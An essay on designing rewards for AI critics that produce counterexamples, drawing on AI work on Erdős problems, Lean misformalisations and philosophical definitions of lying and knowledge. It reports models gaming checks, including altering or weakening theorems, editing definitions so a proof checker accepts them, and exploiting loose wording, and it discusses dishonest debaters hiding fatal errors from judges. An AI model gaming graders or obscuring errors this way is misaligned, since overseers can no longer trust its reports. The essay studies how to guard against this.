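So nearly four in five of the correct answers solved a problem that Erdős hadn't meant to ask. Most of the time the cause was ambiguous notation or definitions. Feng and colleagues hadn't given the agent the conventions on Bloom's site, and it read technical terms in other valid senses. For example, "convolution" can mean more than one way of combining two functions. In other cases somebody had copied a problem wrongly or left something out, either on the website or in Erdős's own papers.

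The proportion would probably have been lower if the agent had received the conventions. It also covers proofs as well as counterexamples, so it can't be used to predict how often a philosophical critic would exploit a loose reading. Feng and colleagues' account of which step took the most work carries over better to philosophy. They report that the longest and most arduous step was finding out whether a correct solution was already in the literature and whether it addressed the intended problem, and that formal verification can't help with either.

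A misread problem can have a nontrivial answer, so a grader can't catch every misreading by rejecting answers that look too easy. Problem 75 is an example. It concerns whether there is an infinite graph of a certain kind, where a graph is a set of points with lines joining some of them. Aletheia correctly solved the problem as the website stated it, and that problem wasn't trivial. The website had copied the question accurately from a 1995 paper by Erdős, so checking the quotation against its source would not have revealed the error. But outside experts pointed out that Erdős had misstated his own question in that paper, though he had stated it correctly in two others.

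Asking the person who posed the problem works better, if that person is alive. *ProofCouncil* (2026) collected open problems from mathematicians at ETH Zurich, ran an agent on them, and sent the answers back. Of the 21 answers that mathematicians had judged, five were complete solutions, two looked promising but still needed checking, and two were correct solutions to easier versions of the problems. The share that solved an easier version is smaller than Feng and colleagues found, though 21 answers is very few.

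A model can also make its problem easier by changing it. *QED* (2026) describes models that altered a quantifier, strengthened an assumption or proved a special case, then presented the result as the original theorem, and classes this as reward hacking. *A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) describes a cruder version. If a submission can edit a definition that the target relies on, it can make the target trivially true, and the proof checker will accept it. Both are similar to misquoting a defender. A grader can prevent them by locking the text of the target, but locking doesn't help if the text was loosely worded to begin with.

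### Conjectures refuted exactly as stated

Erdős's problems come from scattered papers, but the author of a new conjecture usually supplies the definitions and context alongside it. Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, sampled 200 recent mathematics preprints and took one conjecture from each. They gave the conjectures to OpenAI's models in three passes and sent only the unresolved ones on to the next pass:

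| Pass | Model | Proposed counterexamples | Proposed proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 49 | 33 |
| 2 | GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 15 | 11 |
| 3 | GPT-6 Astra Pro | 6 | 11 |

In the first pass the model had the whole paper, and the prompt told it to interpret the conjecture "in the spirit that the authors intended". Even so, some of the 70 counterexamples were very small objects, including the trivial group, which has one element, and a graph with a single vertex, which the model labelled a "literal counterexample". Some answers included a "Scope" paragraph explaining that the counterexample refuted the conjecture exactly as stated, and often listing changes to the conjecture that would block it. Jenne and colleagues suspect that the amended conjecture was at least sometimes the intended one.

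In those answers, the model had already drawn the distinction a grader would need, but none of the three verdicts the prompt allowed (proof, counterexample and unresolved) fits a conjecture that is false as printed and perhaps true as meant. The instruction to respect the authors' intentions might have worked better with a verdict for that case, though nobody has tested this here.

Jenne and colleagues then had each counterexample classified by a new instance of the model that had produced it. About 60% of the first- and second-pass counterexamples that had passed an earlier review were "off-the-shelf", meaning that they would be on a specialist's standard list of things to try. In the third pass, five of the six were nontrivial modifications of known objects. The reviewing model also judged that a significant portion of the counterexamples in the first two passes relied on imprecise statements.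 One review described a case as exploiting a missing hypothesis.

The stronger model may explain part of the change in the third pass. But the conjectures with loose wording are also the easiest to refute, so they would tend to leave the sample early whichever model came next. Machines are good at searching a standard list. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* reports that the mathematician Timothy Gowers lists this as one of eight ways of finding an example, and as one of those that benefit from volume. A trainer who gave the same reward for every counterexample would be rewarding this kind of search, and each unstated condition in a conjecture gives it one more chance to succeed.

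No expert checked these classifications, and a model that makes a mistake in a counterexample may repeat it when reviewing the counterexample. Jenne and colleagues say that their figures aren't rates of newly solved problems. The small examples are easier to trust, since a reader can see that a conjecture about groups probably wasn't meant to cover the group with one element.

### How statements go wrong

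*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of 7,559 mathematical statements that Google DeepMind and outside contributors have written in Lean, a language in which a program can check proofs. Writing a statement in Lean forces the author to spell out everything, and so brings loose wording to light. The team calls a Lean statement that doesn't capture the intended mathematics a misformalisation. It sorted 291 that contributors had fixed into six types:

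| Type | Where the fault lies | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic | Translation into Lean | 9 | A bracket in the wrong place |
| Semantic | Translation into Lean | 103 | Forgetting that Lean's natural numbers include 0 |
| Misrepresentation | Translation into Lean | 140 | Leaving out a condition that the source states |
| Implicit conventions | Source is accurate but lacks detail | 23 | The source means "for all large enough N" and doesn't write it |
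| Reporting | Source isn't as intended | 15 | A later paper drops "at most" from the original |
| Mathematical | Source isn't as intended | 1 | Erdős's problem 728 |

The translator was at fault in 252 of the 291 cases (87%), and in the other 39 the problem began in the informal text. Those 39 are the better comparison for a philosopher's definition, which nobody has to translate into Lean. But a grader that paraphrases a definition before scoring a case can also make translation mistakes. The 291 cases may be only part of the total, since *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) reports 511 merged fixes by 2 October 2026.

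The mathematician Ben Green asked, roughly, whether two sets of whole numbers between 1 and N must have a composite number among their sums if each set has at least N^0.49 members. A composite number is a product of two smaller whole numbers, such as 6 or 15. An early Lean version asked this for every N from 1 upwards. If N = 1 and both sets contain only the number 1, each set is large enough, since 1^0.49 = 1, but the only sum is 2, which is prime, so the conjecture as written is false. Green was implicitly asking about large N, so the example doesn't bear on his question.

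Erdős's problem 978 asks whether a polynomial f of degree k takes infinitely many values f(n) that are (k − 2)-power-free, meaning that no prime raised to the power k − 2 divides them. If k = 3, no prime can divide f(n), so f(n) must be 1 or −1, which happens only finitely often. And if some prime raised to the power k − 2 divides every value of f, no value qualifies. Both cases correctly give a negative answer, but neither addresses what Erdős wanted to know. After several attempts to write the problem in Lean, the statement included the conditions that k is greater than 3, that k isn't a power of two, and that no prime power divides every value of f in this way.

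In problem 728 the loose wording made the answer a trivial yes. Write a! for the product of the whole numbers from 1 to a. For given positive constants ε and C, the problem asks for whole numbers a, b and n such that:

- a and b are both greater than εn;
- a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)!;
- a + b exceeds n by more than C log n.

If ε is below 1, a = b = n is a solution. Both products equal n!·n!, so one divides the other, and a + b exceeds n by n, which is more than C log n once n is large. The corrected Lean statement blocks this by requiring a + b − n to lie between C log n and C′ log n, for a larger constant C′, and by taking ε to be small. Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, mentions that the easy solutions can also be excluded by requiring a and b to be at most (1 − ε)n.

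### Should a trainer pay for audits?

Some of these literal refutations are useful. In the *Formal Conjectures* project, an AI system called AlphaProof regularly tries to prove and disprove the collection's statements. When people inspect the results, they mostly find misformalisations. They correct the Lean version, and often the source as well, and the project has prompted Bloom to clarify many of the statements on his site. Used this way, a disproof helps improve the wording for the next person who works on the problem.

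An audit can find errors even in very careful work. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* contains 50 statements from that journal that its team wrote in Lean and reviewed. The team then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra search for errors. In 11 papers, the models found mistakes in the team's Lean versions. In seven, the paper itself had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, and the theorem was false without it. The team checked these findings by hand. Specialists supply such assumptions without noticing, so the omissions don't threaten the theorems, but someone who uses the printed statement in a formal proof can derive a contradiction from it.

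A philosopher can also benefit from an audit. The forger example might lead the defender to write "say or write", and the example of the man at the mirror might lead her to add "to someone". Both changes are easy to make, and each answers a question the next reader would otherwise have.

Problems arise when an audit of the wording earns as much as a refutation of the idea. Seven theorems in 50 from a leading mathematics journal were false as printed, so a critic rewarded for literal refutations could earn many rewards there without finding a mistake in anyone's mathematics. Philosophical definitions give such a critic even more opportunities, because ordinary language leaves so much unsaid. The definition of lying doesn't mention people who are testing a microphone, talking in their sleep or reading an eye chart aloud. Each of these cases could earn a reward and add a clause to the definition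 without changing the defender's idea of lying.

Mathematics also has a stopping point that philosophy lacks. *Formal Conjectures* notes that the risk of a misstatement lasts until somebody fully proves the statement. A full proof gives the people working on the statement good evidence that it means what they intended. Philosophers get no comparable evidence that a definition of lying has enough clauses.

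One answer is to reward audits separately from refutations. The critic would label each submission as one or the other, and an audit would have to name the reading it attacks and propose a better wording. It would earn a small reward, with a limit for each target, and only if readers who hadn't seen the case agreed that the new wording was clearer. A critic that labelled an audit as a refutation would earn nothing. The critic could then submit a single-vertex graph as an audit. This would also ease the pressure on graders, who otherwise have to choose between full marks for a technicality and no marks for a correct observation.

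Even with the split, someone must judge what the defender meant, which is the judgement that took Feng and colleagues' mathematicians so long. The split only makes mistakes in that judgement less harmful. It could also undervalue good cases. If "assert" is an admissible reading of "say", the actor refutes only some readings of the definition of lying, so her case would count as an audit. Yet the dispute over why she isn't lying is about what lying is. A trainer who gave every audit the same small reward would reward her case no more than the forger's, which shows that people can lie in writing.

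The history of problem 728 is a small example of giving credit in two parts. On 4 January 2026, Kevin Barreto announced a proof he had obtained with GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a system that writes proofs in Lean. The wording on Bloom's site was vague at the time, so nobody was sure that the proof addressed the version Erdős had intended. Sothanaphan recounts that participants in the site's forum agreed to count it as a partial result and settled which version they regarded as the real problem. The next day, Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to that version, and Aristotle produced a formal proof on 6 January. According to Google DeepMind's page for the problem, the result "appears to answer the question in the spirit it was intended". In the theorem, a + b − n lies between two multiples of log n, and a and b are both below (1 − ε)n, so the result holds under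 either way of excluding the easy solutions.

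## Trivial and incoherent cases

Even when a critic quotes a definition correctly and reads every word as its defender does, the case itself can be worthless. Let D be the description that the critic submits, and let c be a case that fits it. A submission can then fail in four ways:

- The definition already classifies the case correctly, so T(c) = V(c).
- The case repeats an earlier one, with changes only to details that affect neither T(c) nor V(c).
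- The description assumes the verdict. The critic states what V(c) is, instead of giving facts from which a reader could judge it.
- The description doesn't pick out a definite case. Either nothing could fit D, or D fits some cases where T(c) ≠ V(c) and others where T(c) = V(c).

A smuggler who hides forty watches in his suitcase and tells a customs officer that it holds only clothes is lying, and the definition of lying correctly counts him as lying, so he is not a counterexample. A grader is unlikely to miss this, but similar mistakes become more likely once the defender has repaired the definition a few times. If she adds that the speaker must intend to be believed, the actor playing the queen is no longer a counterexample, but a careless grader may still accept the case because it is familiar. When Drucker and Mahowald had models from three developers repair definitions for fifty rounds,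 the average definition grew from 11 words to 95. A grader has to apply every clause of a 95-word definition to tell whether it handles the case.

The case of an actor playing a king who says that his wife has died is only a variation on the queen's case. Malmgren (2011), in *Rationalism and the Content of Intuitive Judgements*, explains why such changes don't matter. If you judge that a character in a story lacks knowledge, you should judge the same if he has a different name, has two sons or dislikes cabbage, because your reasons don't depend on those details. The novelist who wasn't born in Lisbon is a different case, because the defender could deal with her by limiting the definition to speech, and the actor would still be a counterexample.

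A grader that scores each submission separately can't catch repeats, because each one is correct on its own. This matters in reinforcement learning, where a model often attempts the same problem many times. Showing the model earlier counterexamples may not improve its new ones. In Drucker and Mahowald's experiment, the judge accepted 35% of Claude Opus 4.5's counterexamples when the model saw the earlier ones and 36% when it didn't. They didn't count repeats, though, so this is only indirect evidence.

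### The believing liar

Suppose a critic submits this: "Martin tells his wife that he locked the back door. He fully believes that he locked it. Martin is lying." By the definition, Martin isn't lying, since he believes what he says. If he is lying, as the critic states, the definition is too narrow.

Martin's case fails because the critic asserts that Martin is lying but gives no reason to think so. Without the last sentence, the case describes a man honestly telling his wife that he locked the door, and nobody would call that a lie. So far the case contradicts only the definition, as every genuine counterexample does, so a grader that rejected cases for contradicting the definition would never accept a genuine one.

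Malmgren's rule is that a proper description stays neutral on the properties whose connection is in question. Grundmann and Horvath (2014), in *Thought experiments and the problem of deviant realizations*, think this is too strict. They argue that a writer testing whether justified true belief is always knowledge may stipulate that a belief is justified and true, and need only leave open whether the person *knows*. Similarly, a critic of our definition may stipulate what Martin says and believes, which settles T(c), but not that he is lying, which is V(c).

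Critics can also build the verdict into a case with a single word, by writing that Martin "deceitfully" assured his wife or "perjured himself". A grader can check for this by removing the loaded words and asking a new reader for a verdict. Banning the word "lie" would be too crude, because a critic can use it and still leave the verdict open, as in "If Martin is lying, it is only because of what he tells his wife." Grundmann and Horvath use "knows" in this way.

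It may still be possible to lie while believing what you say. Mary believed every word she told John about Valentino, but some philosophers would say she lied. Her case is a fair submission because the critic describes what she said and what she hid, and lets the reader decide whether she lied.

### Joe and the slow clock

Philosophers have studied descriptions with gaps mostly through Gettier stories, in which a justified belief is true only by luck. Edmund Gettier used such cases in 1963 to attack the theory that knowledge is justified true belief. Ichikawa and Jarvis (2009), in *Thought-experiment intuitions and truth in fiction*, tell one about Joe, who has an appointment with Mr Pumbleton at 10:30. Joe sees a wall clock that reads 10:15 and concludes that Pumbleton expects him in fifteen minutes. The clock is slow and it is already 10:30, but because of a secretary's mistake, Pumbleton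 thinks the appointment is at 10:45. Joe's belief is justified and true, but he doesn't seem to know it.

Ichikawa and Jarvis then add details that reverse this verdict in two different ways:

- Dozens of other clocks hang on the wall, each showing a different time, and Joe ignores them. His belief is no longer justified.
- Joe knows that Pumbleton is watching him on closed-circuit television and will correctly predict that he needs fifteen minutes to reach the office. Now Joe does know.

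Every sentence of the original story can remain true in both versions, so the text alone doesn't entail that anyone has a justified true belief without knowledge. Timothy Williamson made this point in 2007. In a passage that Grundmann and Horvath quote, he doubts that any writer could list every detail that might interfere.

Philosophers disagree about what readers are judging when they say that Joe doesn't know. Williamson thinks they are judging a conditional, that if someone were in the position described, he would have a justified true belief without knowledge. On his view, strange versions of the story don't matter, because they aren't what would happen. Ichikawa and Jarvis object that a real man might, unknown to the storyteller, fit every sentence of Joe's story and also have ignored a wall of disagreeing clocks. Williamson's conditional would then be false, yet the story seems as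 good as before. Williamson accepts that the story would be defective in that case.

Ichikawa and Jarvis distinguish the text from the story, which includes many things readers take to be true without being told. If a story has a professor in it, readers assume he has two eyes and isn't a wizard. They likewise assume that Joe isn't surrounded by disagreeing clocks, so the story they have in mind contains a justified true belief without knowledge.

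On Malmgren's weaker proposal, readers judge only that someone *could* fit the description and have a justified true belief without knowledge. One suitable version of the case is enough, so the strange versions are irrelevant.

Malmgren's claim is all a philosopher needs to refute the theory, but it would make a bad rule for a reward. Suppose a critic submits, "A woman tells her brother that she ate the last slice of cake. She doesn't believe it." The definition correctly counts her as lying if she is covering for her son. But if her brother has icing on his chin and she is being sarcastic, she isn't lying, and the definition is wrong. A grader that required only one possible version in which she isn't lying would reward the critic, even though the critic never mentioned sarcasm and the grader had to find the counterexample itself.

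### A fair rule for filling out a story

A fair rule would fill the gaps as an ordinary reader does and then hold both sides to the result:

1. Every sentence of the description is true of the case.
2. Where the critic leaves something out, the grader assumes what a reader who hasn't seen the definition would assume.
3. The critic earns the reward only if some possible case fits the description, filled out in this way, and T(c) ≠ V(c) for every case that does.
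4. Neither the critic nor the defender may add details afterwards.

The story about the cake fails because most readers would assume the woman is telling an ordinary lie. It would have passed if the critic had written that she was being sarcastic. The rule also prevents a defender from rescuing the definition by supposing that the actor playing the queen secretly wants the audience to think her real husband is dead.

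The third condition includes possibility because, if nothing could fit a description, "every case that fits it is a counterexample" is trivially true. Grundmann and Horvath notice this about their own example: if their story were incoherent, the conditional from the story to the verdict would still hold, but the premise that the story is possible would be false. A grader that checked only whether the verdict follows from the story would therefore accept any contradictory story.

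The second condition leaves readers to fill the gaps in the story because a general rule for doing so is very hard to write. Malmgren tries several. One excludes any extra fact that, together with the story, would give the character knowledge or undermine his justification. But then the rule alone guarantees the verdict, and the story is unnecessary. A grader that filled each gap in whatever way made the submission succeed would make the same mistake.

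Readers can follow such a rule without being able to state it. Saint-Germier, in *Getting Gettier Straight*, argues that the default interpretation of a Gettier story already excludes the strange versions, and that readers need no training in the theory of knowledge to interpret it this way. If he is right, a trainer could ask ordinary readers, or a model that hasn't seen the definition, to answer a few factual questions about each case before anyone scores it.

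### Why length helps the cheater

A critic can also close gaps in a story by adding stipulations. Grundmann and Horvath do this with a story in which Smith sees his colleague Jones driving a Ford and infers that someone in the office owns one. Jones doesn't own a Ford, but Brown does. They add that Smith's beliefs are justified, that this inference is his only justification at the time, and that if he knows, he knows only in virtue of the facts described.

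Each added detail can also introduce a mistake. Saint-Germier points out that Smith must rely on background beliefs too, for example about how driving a car relates to owning it, so the word "only" may misdescribe the case. Grundmann and Horvath admit that some philosophers think no false belief is justified. On that view the longer story is incoherent, because in it Smith's belief about Jones is both false and justified.

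Even a short story can contain an error that is easy to miss. In Malmgren's version, Jones no longer owns a Ford because someone stole his, and he now drives a rented one. But people still own their stolen cars. Grundmann and Horvath, who credit Peter Klein with the point, have Jones sell the car instead. The error is harmless because it can easily be fixed without changing the verdict. But a critic rewarded for each accepted case could hide a contradiction on which the verdict depends.

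Suppose a critic's story begins with a dealer who finds a crack in a violin on Monday and fills it with wax. On Thursday he tells a customer that the violin has no cracks. Several pages later, the story says he first learned of the crack on Friday, from a repairer. This is a contradiction like the one in the believing liar case, but its two halves are pages apart. A reader who remembers Monday will judge that the dealer lied. A grader that looks up what he believed on Thursday will find that he thought the violin was sound, so by the definition he didn't lie. The definition seems too narrow only because the reader's verdict relies on the Monday detail and the definition is applied to the Friday one. If the critic removed either detail, the definition would give the right answer.

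A critic can plant a single contradiction in a story, and the grader may have to check many combinations of details to find it. A story with n details has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might clash, so ten details make 45 pairs and 200 make 19,900. Checking pairs isn't always enough. Any two of the statements "Ann is older than Ben", "Ben is older than Clare" and "Clare is older than Ann" can be true together, but all three can't.

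Ichikawa and Jarvis accept that checking a whole story for coherence would take a great deal of computation, but they reply that readers don't need to do it, because an assumed detail that clashed with the rest wouldn't be true in the story. This reply works for details that the reader supplies, but not when two sentences that the critic wrote contradict each other. Dohrn (2016), in *Fiction and Thought Experiment*, also objects that nothing guarantees that fiction is logically coherent. A reader who is used to overlooking small inconsistencies in novels may also overlook the critic's.

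Some graders may also prefer long submissions. Drucker and Mahowald suggest, as a possible explanation for their results, that models may treat the length of a definition or counterexample as a sign of quality.

### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano found a similar problem in 2020 while studying AI debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers to a question and a human judges who is right. They tested a version with human debaters and reported in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater could often make an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem and had no fix for it.

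*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) uses the example of testing whether a number is prime. Suppose a debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two 300-digit primes. The debater splits the claim into thousands of smaller ones, each being that the number has no factor in a certain range. The opponent can quickly show that the number isn't prime, so at least one of the smaller claims must be false. But to identify which, the opponent would have to find a factor, and nobody knows a practical way to do that on an ordinary computer. The debater may not know which claim is false either.

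In the 2025 paper, the opponent, now called the estimator, assigns a probability to each claim instead of picking out the false one. An estimator that can't tell which of a thousand claims is false can be slightly unsure of all of them. Its probabilities can be imperfect as long as the prover, the debater who made the claims, can't feasibly tell them apart from the truth.

The protocol is a theoretical result, and its guarantee relies on assumptions about how stable an argument is when the probabilities change slightly. It may not carry over easily to the violin dealer, since a single contradiction among hundreds of details would make his case impossible.

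A trainer who rewards counterexamples can more simply limit their length. Some questions need long arguments, but many good counterexamples are short. The actor's and novelist's cases each take two or three sentences. If a case has ten details, a grader can check all 45 pairs of details. A strict limit would exclude some good cases that need more explanation, and critics would have to rely more on what readers assume.

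### Cases that only look impossible

A grader that rejected every strange case would reject some good counterexamples. Ichikawa and Jarvis imagine a planet with oceans of orange juice, where a man sinks and suffocates as his lungs fill with juice. Most English speakers would say he drowned. So the definition "To drown is to die because water fills your lungs" is too narrow, even if no such planet exists. Drucker and Mahowald's graders put confusing, unrealistic and irrelevant scenarios in one category. That suited their experiment, since they had asked for realistic cases, but a grader for a general reward needs to separate strange cases from unclear ones.

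Other cases seem to contradict themselves, and assessing them requires working out whether they do. A woman whose memory is failing writes in her diary, "I have repaid my sister." She hasn't, and she wants to read the entry a year later and believe it. A critic submits this as a case of lying to oneself. If it is one, the traditional definition of lying is too narrow, because it requires a statement to another person.

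Lying to yourself sounds impossible, but the woman can disbelieve the statement this March and be taken in by it next March without contradiction. A critic of the traditional definition may well want to ask whether this is really lying and whether her later self counts as another person.

To tell her case from nonsense, a grader can list the stated facts in chronological order, leaving out the word "lie" and the definition. The diary entry passes this test, but the violin dealer fails because he can't find the crack on Monday and first learn of it on Friday. The grader should ignore any contradiction that depends on a disputed theory. For example, a philosopher who thinks that false beliefs are never justified may reject the longer story about Smith, but the grader can't call it nonsense without taking his side. The grader can also ask the critic to identify the part that looks impossible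 and explain why it is possible.

Roy Sorensen's *Thought Experiments* (1992) treats a thought experiment as a small set of claims that can't all be true, one of which is that the imagined case is possible. So a defender's reply that the case couldn't happen may be legitimate, but she should give a reason for it.

Kathleen Wilkes was more sceptical of far-fetched cases. In *Real People* (1988), she criticised philosophers who draw conclusions about personal identity from people who split in two like amoebas. She argued that we know too little about a world where people do this to say what would follow. The orange-juice ocean avoids this problem because the planet's other differences hardly matter to whether the man drowned.

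A trainer can test for this by separately asking several readers what happened in the case before asking for their verdicts. Readers of the diary story will probably agree on what the woman did but disagree about whether it was a lie, which is a real dispute about lying. If readers can't agree on what happened, the description leaves out too much, even if it is long.

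## Correct counterexamples that leave the defender's view standing

A man asleep beside his wife says clearly, "I've sold the car." He hasn't sold it, and he still believes he owns it, since people keep their beliefs while they sleep. By the definition "To lie is to say something when you don't believe it's true", he would be lying, but he obviously isn't.

The critic who submits this case has quoted the definition exactly, described a clear and possible situation and given the right verdict. The defender could defend the definition by saying that "say" meant "assert", but suppose she has already agreed that it means "put into words". Then she has to admit that the definition is wrong. She adds "deliberately", so that it reads "To lie is to deliberately say something when you don't believe it's true", but her view of lying hasn't changed.

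So T(c) ≠ V(c), but the mismatch doesn't matter. A correct counterexample is an edge case if a small repair deals with it and keeps everything the defender wanted from the definition. The traditional definition doesn't even need the repair, because it requires a liar to make a statement. On Chisholm and Feehan's account, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person who makes a statement intends the hearer to believe that he means to use the words in one of their standard senses, and a sleeper has no such intention.

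### A lie that deceives nobody

In 2006 the philosopher Thomas Carson described a student whom a college dean accuses of cheating in an exam. The student did cheat, and the dean knows it. But the student knows that the dean never punishes anyone who doesn't confess, so he says "I didn't cheat." He doesn't expect the dean to believe him and isn't trying to make him. Most people would still say that he lied.

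Roy Sorensen named such cases bald-faced lies in 2007. Rudnicki and Odrowąż-Sypniewska retell his example in *Don't be deceived* (2023). Takhlef, an official minder in Saddam Hussein's Iraq, tells a Western journalist that everything Saddam did was good and everything he will do is good. She knows he is lying, and he knows that she knows.

The running definition correctly counts both men as lying, since each says something he doesn't believe. They are a problem for the traditional definition, which requires an intention to deceive, and for anyone who added that condition to deal with the actor playing the queen. *Lies, damned lies, and statistics* reports that everyday English speakers count bald-faced lies as lies, so ordinary usage supports the critic.

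A defender of the traditional definition can't answer by adding a word. She has roughly three options, and each costs her something:

- She can drop the intention to deceive, as many philosophers have. Krstić (2021) lists about ten writers or pairs of writers who have done so since 2006. She then needs something else to keep actors and novelists from counting as liars.
- She can deny that the student lied. Jessica Keiser takes this line about the frightened witness, in a version where everyone in court knows the truth. In Keiser's view the witness isn't asserting anything, only making a move in a courtroom game. Rudnicki and Odrowąż-Sypniewska object that it would then be unclear how he could be guilty of perjury, which courts and lawyers usually take to require an assertion.
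- She can look for somebody whom the speaker does mean to deceive. Rudnicki and Odrowąż-Sypniewska propose that it is an institution. No judge believes the witness, but he wants the court to accept his words as true and put them on the record. Harris, in *Intentionalism and bald-faced lies*, argues that some of these speakers are making irrational attempts to deceive, which may fit a drunk man who insists that he hasn't touched a drop.

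Dropping the condition is a bigger concession than it seems. Jennifer Lackey, whose view Fallis (2015) reports and disputes, calls separating lying from deceit an unhappy divorce because it rules out an obvious explanation of why lying is wrong. Sorensen accepts something like this. According to *Assert What You Know*, he holds that bald-faced lies aren't bad in themselves, since most moral condemnation of lying is aimed at deceit. So the student's denial, unlike the sleeper's remark, has made philosophers reconsider what lying is and what is wrong with it.

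### Four tests of importance

It would be useful to have a rule that separates the student from the sleeper without relying on a grader's sense that one of them is interesting. Let T* be the definition after the repair. Some candidate tests are:

- Length: how many words does T* add to T?
- Other verdicts: for how many cases x, apart from the counterexample itself, is T*(x) ≠ T(x)?
- Reason: does T* still do the job for which the defender held T?
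- Recurrence: can a critic easily find a case of the same kind that refutes T*?

The number of words a repair adds to a definition is the easiest measure of a counterexample's importance to compute, and probably the worst. Sorensen's replacement for the traditional definition says that lying is "just asserting what one does not believe". That is six words after "just", while the Stanford Encyclopedia's wording of the traditional definition has about twenty, so a trainer who used this measure would give the bald-faced lie a negative score. A defender can also make almost any repair short by naming the case, as in "Knowledge is justified true belief, except in Gettier cases". Drucker and Mahowald told their models not to repair definitions by merely listing exceptions, but the longer definitions still came to look like lists.

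Counting how many other verdicts a repair changes gives the wrong result for the job applicant who forged a reference. If the defender changes "say" to "say or write", the definition gives a new verdict on every written lie, including those in letters, tax returns and advertisements. Yet she makes the change without hesitation. Bald-faced lies like the student's are much rarer than written lies, so this test would rank the forger's case far above the student's.

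The student does much better if we ask about the defender's reason for her view. Suppose she held the traditional definition because it made lying a kind of deceit and so explained why lying is wrong. If she now drops the requirement of an intention to deceive, she loses that explanation. But someone else could hold the same definition because she is writing a dictionary for schoolchildren, and she might not mind the change. A counterexample's importance therefore depends partly on who holds the definition and why, so a grader that sees only the definition and the case can't assess it.

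Similar counterexamples recur after the defender adds "deliberately" to exclude the sleeper. The critic can submit a sound engineer who tests a microphone by saying "It's snowing in Cairo." The engineer speaks deliberately and doesn't believe what he says, but he isn't lying. If the defender adds "seriously", the critic can try a language student reading an exercise aloud. Each case is trivial by itself, but they all show that the definition is too broad in the same way, because none of these people, including the actor and the novelist, asserts anything. A defender who adds a new adverb for each case may never notice that requiring an assertion would exclude them all. So a run of edge cases can amount to an important objection even if no single one does, and a grader that scores them one at a time would miss it.

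### Ten coins

Edmund Gettier's first counterexample to the theory that knowledge is justified true belief is useful for checking these tests because it looks so much like an edge case. Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact, Smith will get the job, and he also happens to have ten coins in his pocket. His belief is true and justified, but he doesn't know it. According to the teaching guide *Counterexamples*, the whole paper, including both of its cases, is just 900 words long.

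Nobody had ever needed a theory of knowledge to deal with a case like this, and a defender in 1963 might well have expected to fix it in a few words. Michael Clark tried in the same year. He proposed, roughly, that a person's grounds must not include anything false. This rules out Smith, who reasoned from the falsehood that Jones would get the job. But then suppose that Henry, driving through the country, sees a barn and believes that it is one. He doesn't know that the district is full of painted barn fronts and that he is looking at the only real barn. His belief is true and justified, and he hasn't reasoned from anything false, but many philosophers say that he doesn't know. (People agree less about Henry than about Smith.)

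Linda Zagzebski explained in *The Inescapability of Gettier Problems* (1994) why the cases keep coming back. A critic can make one in two steps:

1. Take a belief that meets the proposed conditions for knowledge except that, by bad luck, it is false.
2. Change the story so that, by a stroke of good luck unconnected with the person's reasons, it is true after all.

The recipe works against any definition that lets a belief meet all the other conditions and still be false. It is the clearest sign that Smith's coins weren't an oddity, and a critic can offer it without waiting for decades of failed repairs. But the recipe came 31 years after the coins, so a grader in 1963 would have had only the story.

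The failed repairs fill a large literature. Weatherson (2003), in *What Good are Counterexamples?*, says that Robert Shope's *The Analysis of Knowledge* contains dozens of interesting accounts that philosophers gave up because they clashed with intuition about a particular case. He adds that virtually all the counterexamples since Gettier are cases that meet the proposed conditions but aren't knowledge. The sleeper, the engineer and the actor also fit this pattern, which suggests that a condition is missing. By contrast, Wittgenstein's counterexamples to definitions of "game" are games that the definitions exclude, which Weatherson thinks we should expect if "game" has no neat definition.

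Gettier's case also does badly on length and on other verdicts. The repaired definition, "justified true belief that isn't true by luck", is only a few words longer and agrees with nearly everything people say about who knows what, though it doesn't explain what counts as luck. Only the defender's reason and the recurrence of the flaw distinguish Gettier's case. People wanted justification in the definition partly to separate knowledge from lucky guesses, and Smith's belief is justified but still true by luck.

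### A sentence nobody would say

A. J. Ayer argued in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936) that a statement which isn't true simply by definition is meaningful only if observation can bear on it. He wanted to show that a good deal of metaphysics is nonsense. In the first version of his test, a statement S passes if S and some other premises together entail an observation statement that those premises don't entail alone. But every statement passes this test. For example, "The Absolute is lazy" and "If the Absolute is lazy, this is white" together entail "This is white", which neither entails alone.

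In the edition of 1946, Ayer repaired the criterion by restricting the extra premises:

- S is directly verifiable if it is an observation statement, or if S and some observation statements entail a further observation statement that they don't entail without S.
- S is indirectly verifiable if S and some other premises entail a directly verifiable statement that those premises don't entail alone. Each premise must be true by definition, directly verifiable, or already shown on independent grounds to be indirectly verifiable.

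The logician Alonzo Church disposed of this in a short review in 1949. Let O₁, O₂ and O₃ be observation statements, none of which entails another, such as "The kettle is hot", "The cup is blue" and "The window is open". Let S be any statement whatever. Church constructed this statement:

D = (not-O₁ and O₂) or (O₃ and not-S)

If S is "The Absolute is lazy", D reads "Either the kettle isn't hot and the cup is blue, or the window is open and the Absolute isn't lazy." The argument then runs as follows:

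1. Suppose D and O₁ are both true. O₁ rules out the left half of D, so the right half is true, and therefore O₃ is. O₁ alone doesn't entail O₃, so D is directly verifiable and is allowed as a premise.
2. Suppose S and D are both true. S rules out the right half of D, so the left half is true, and therefore O₂ is. So S is indirectly verifiable, unless D entails O₂ without any help from S.
3. If D does entail O₂ alone, then so does its right half, which means that O₃ and not-S together entail O₂. O₃ alone doesn't. So not-S is directly verifiable.

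Either S or its denial therefore passes, whatever S is. If a statement is meaningful when its denial is, Ayer's criterion excludes nothing.

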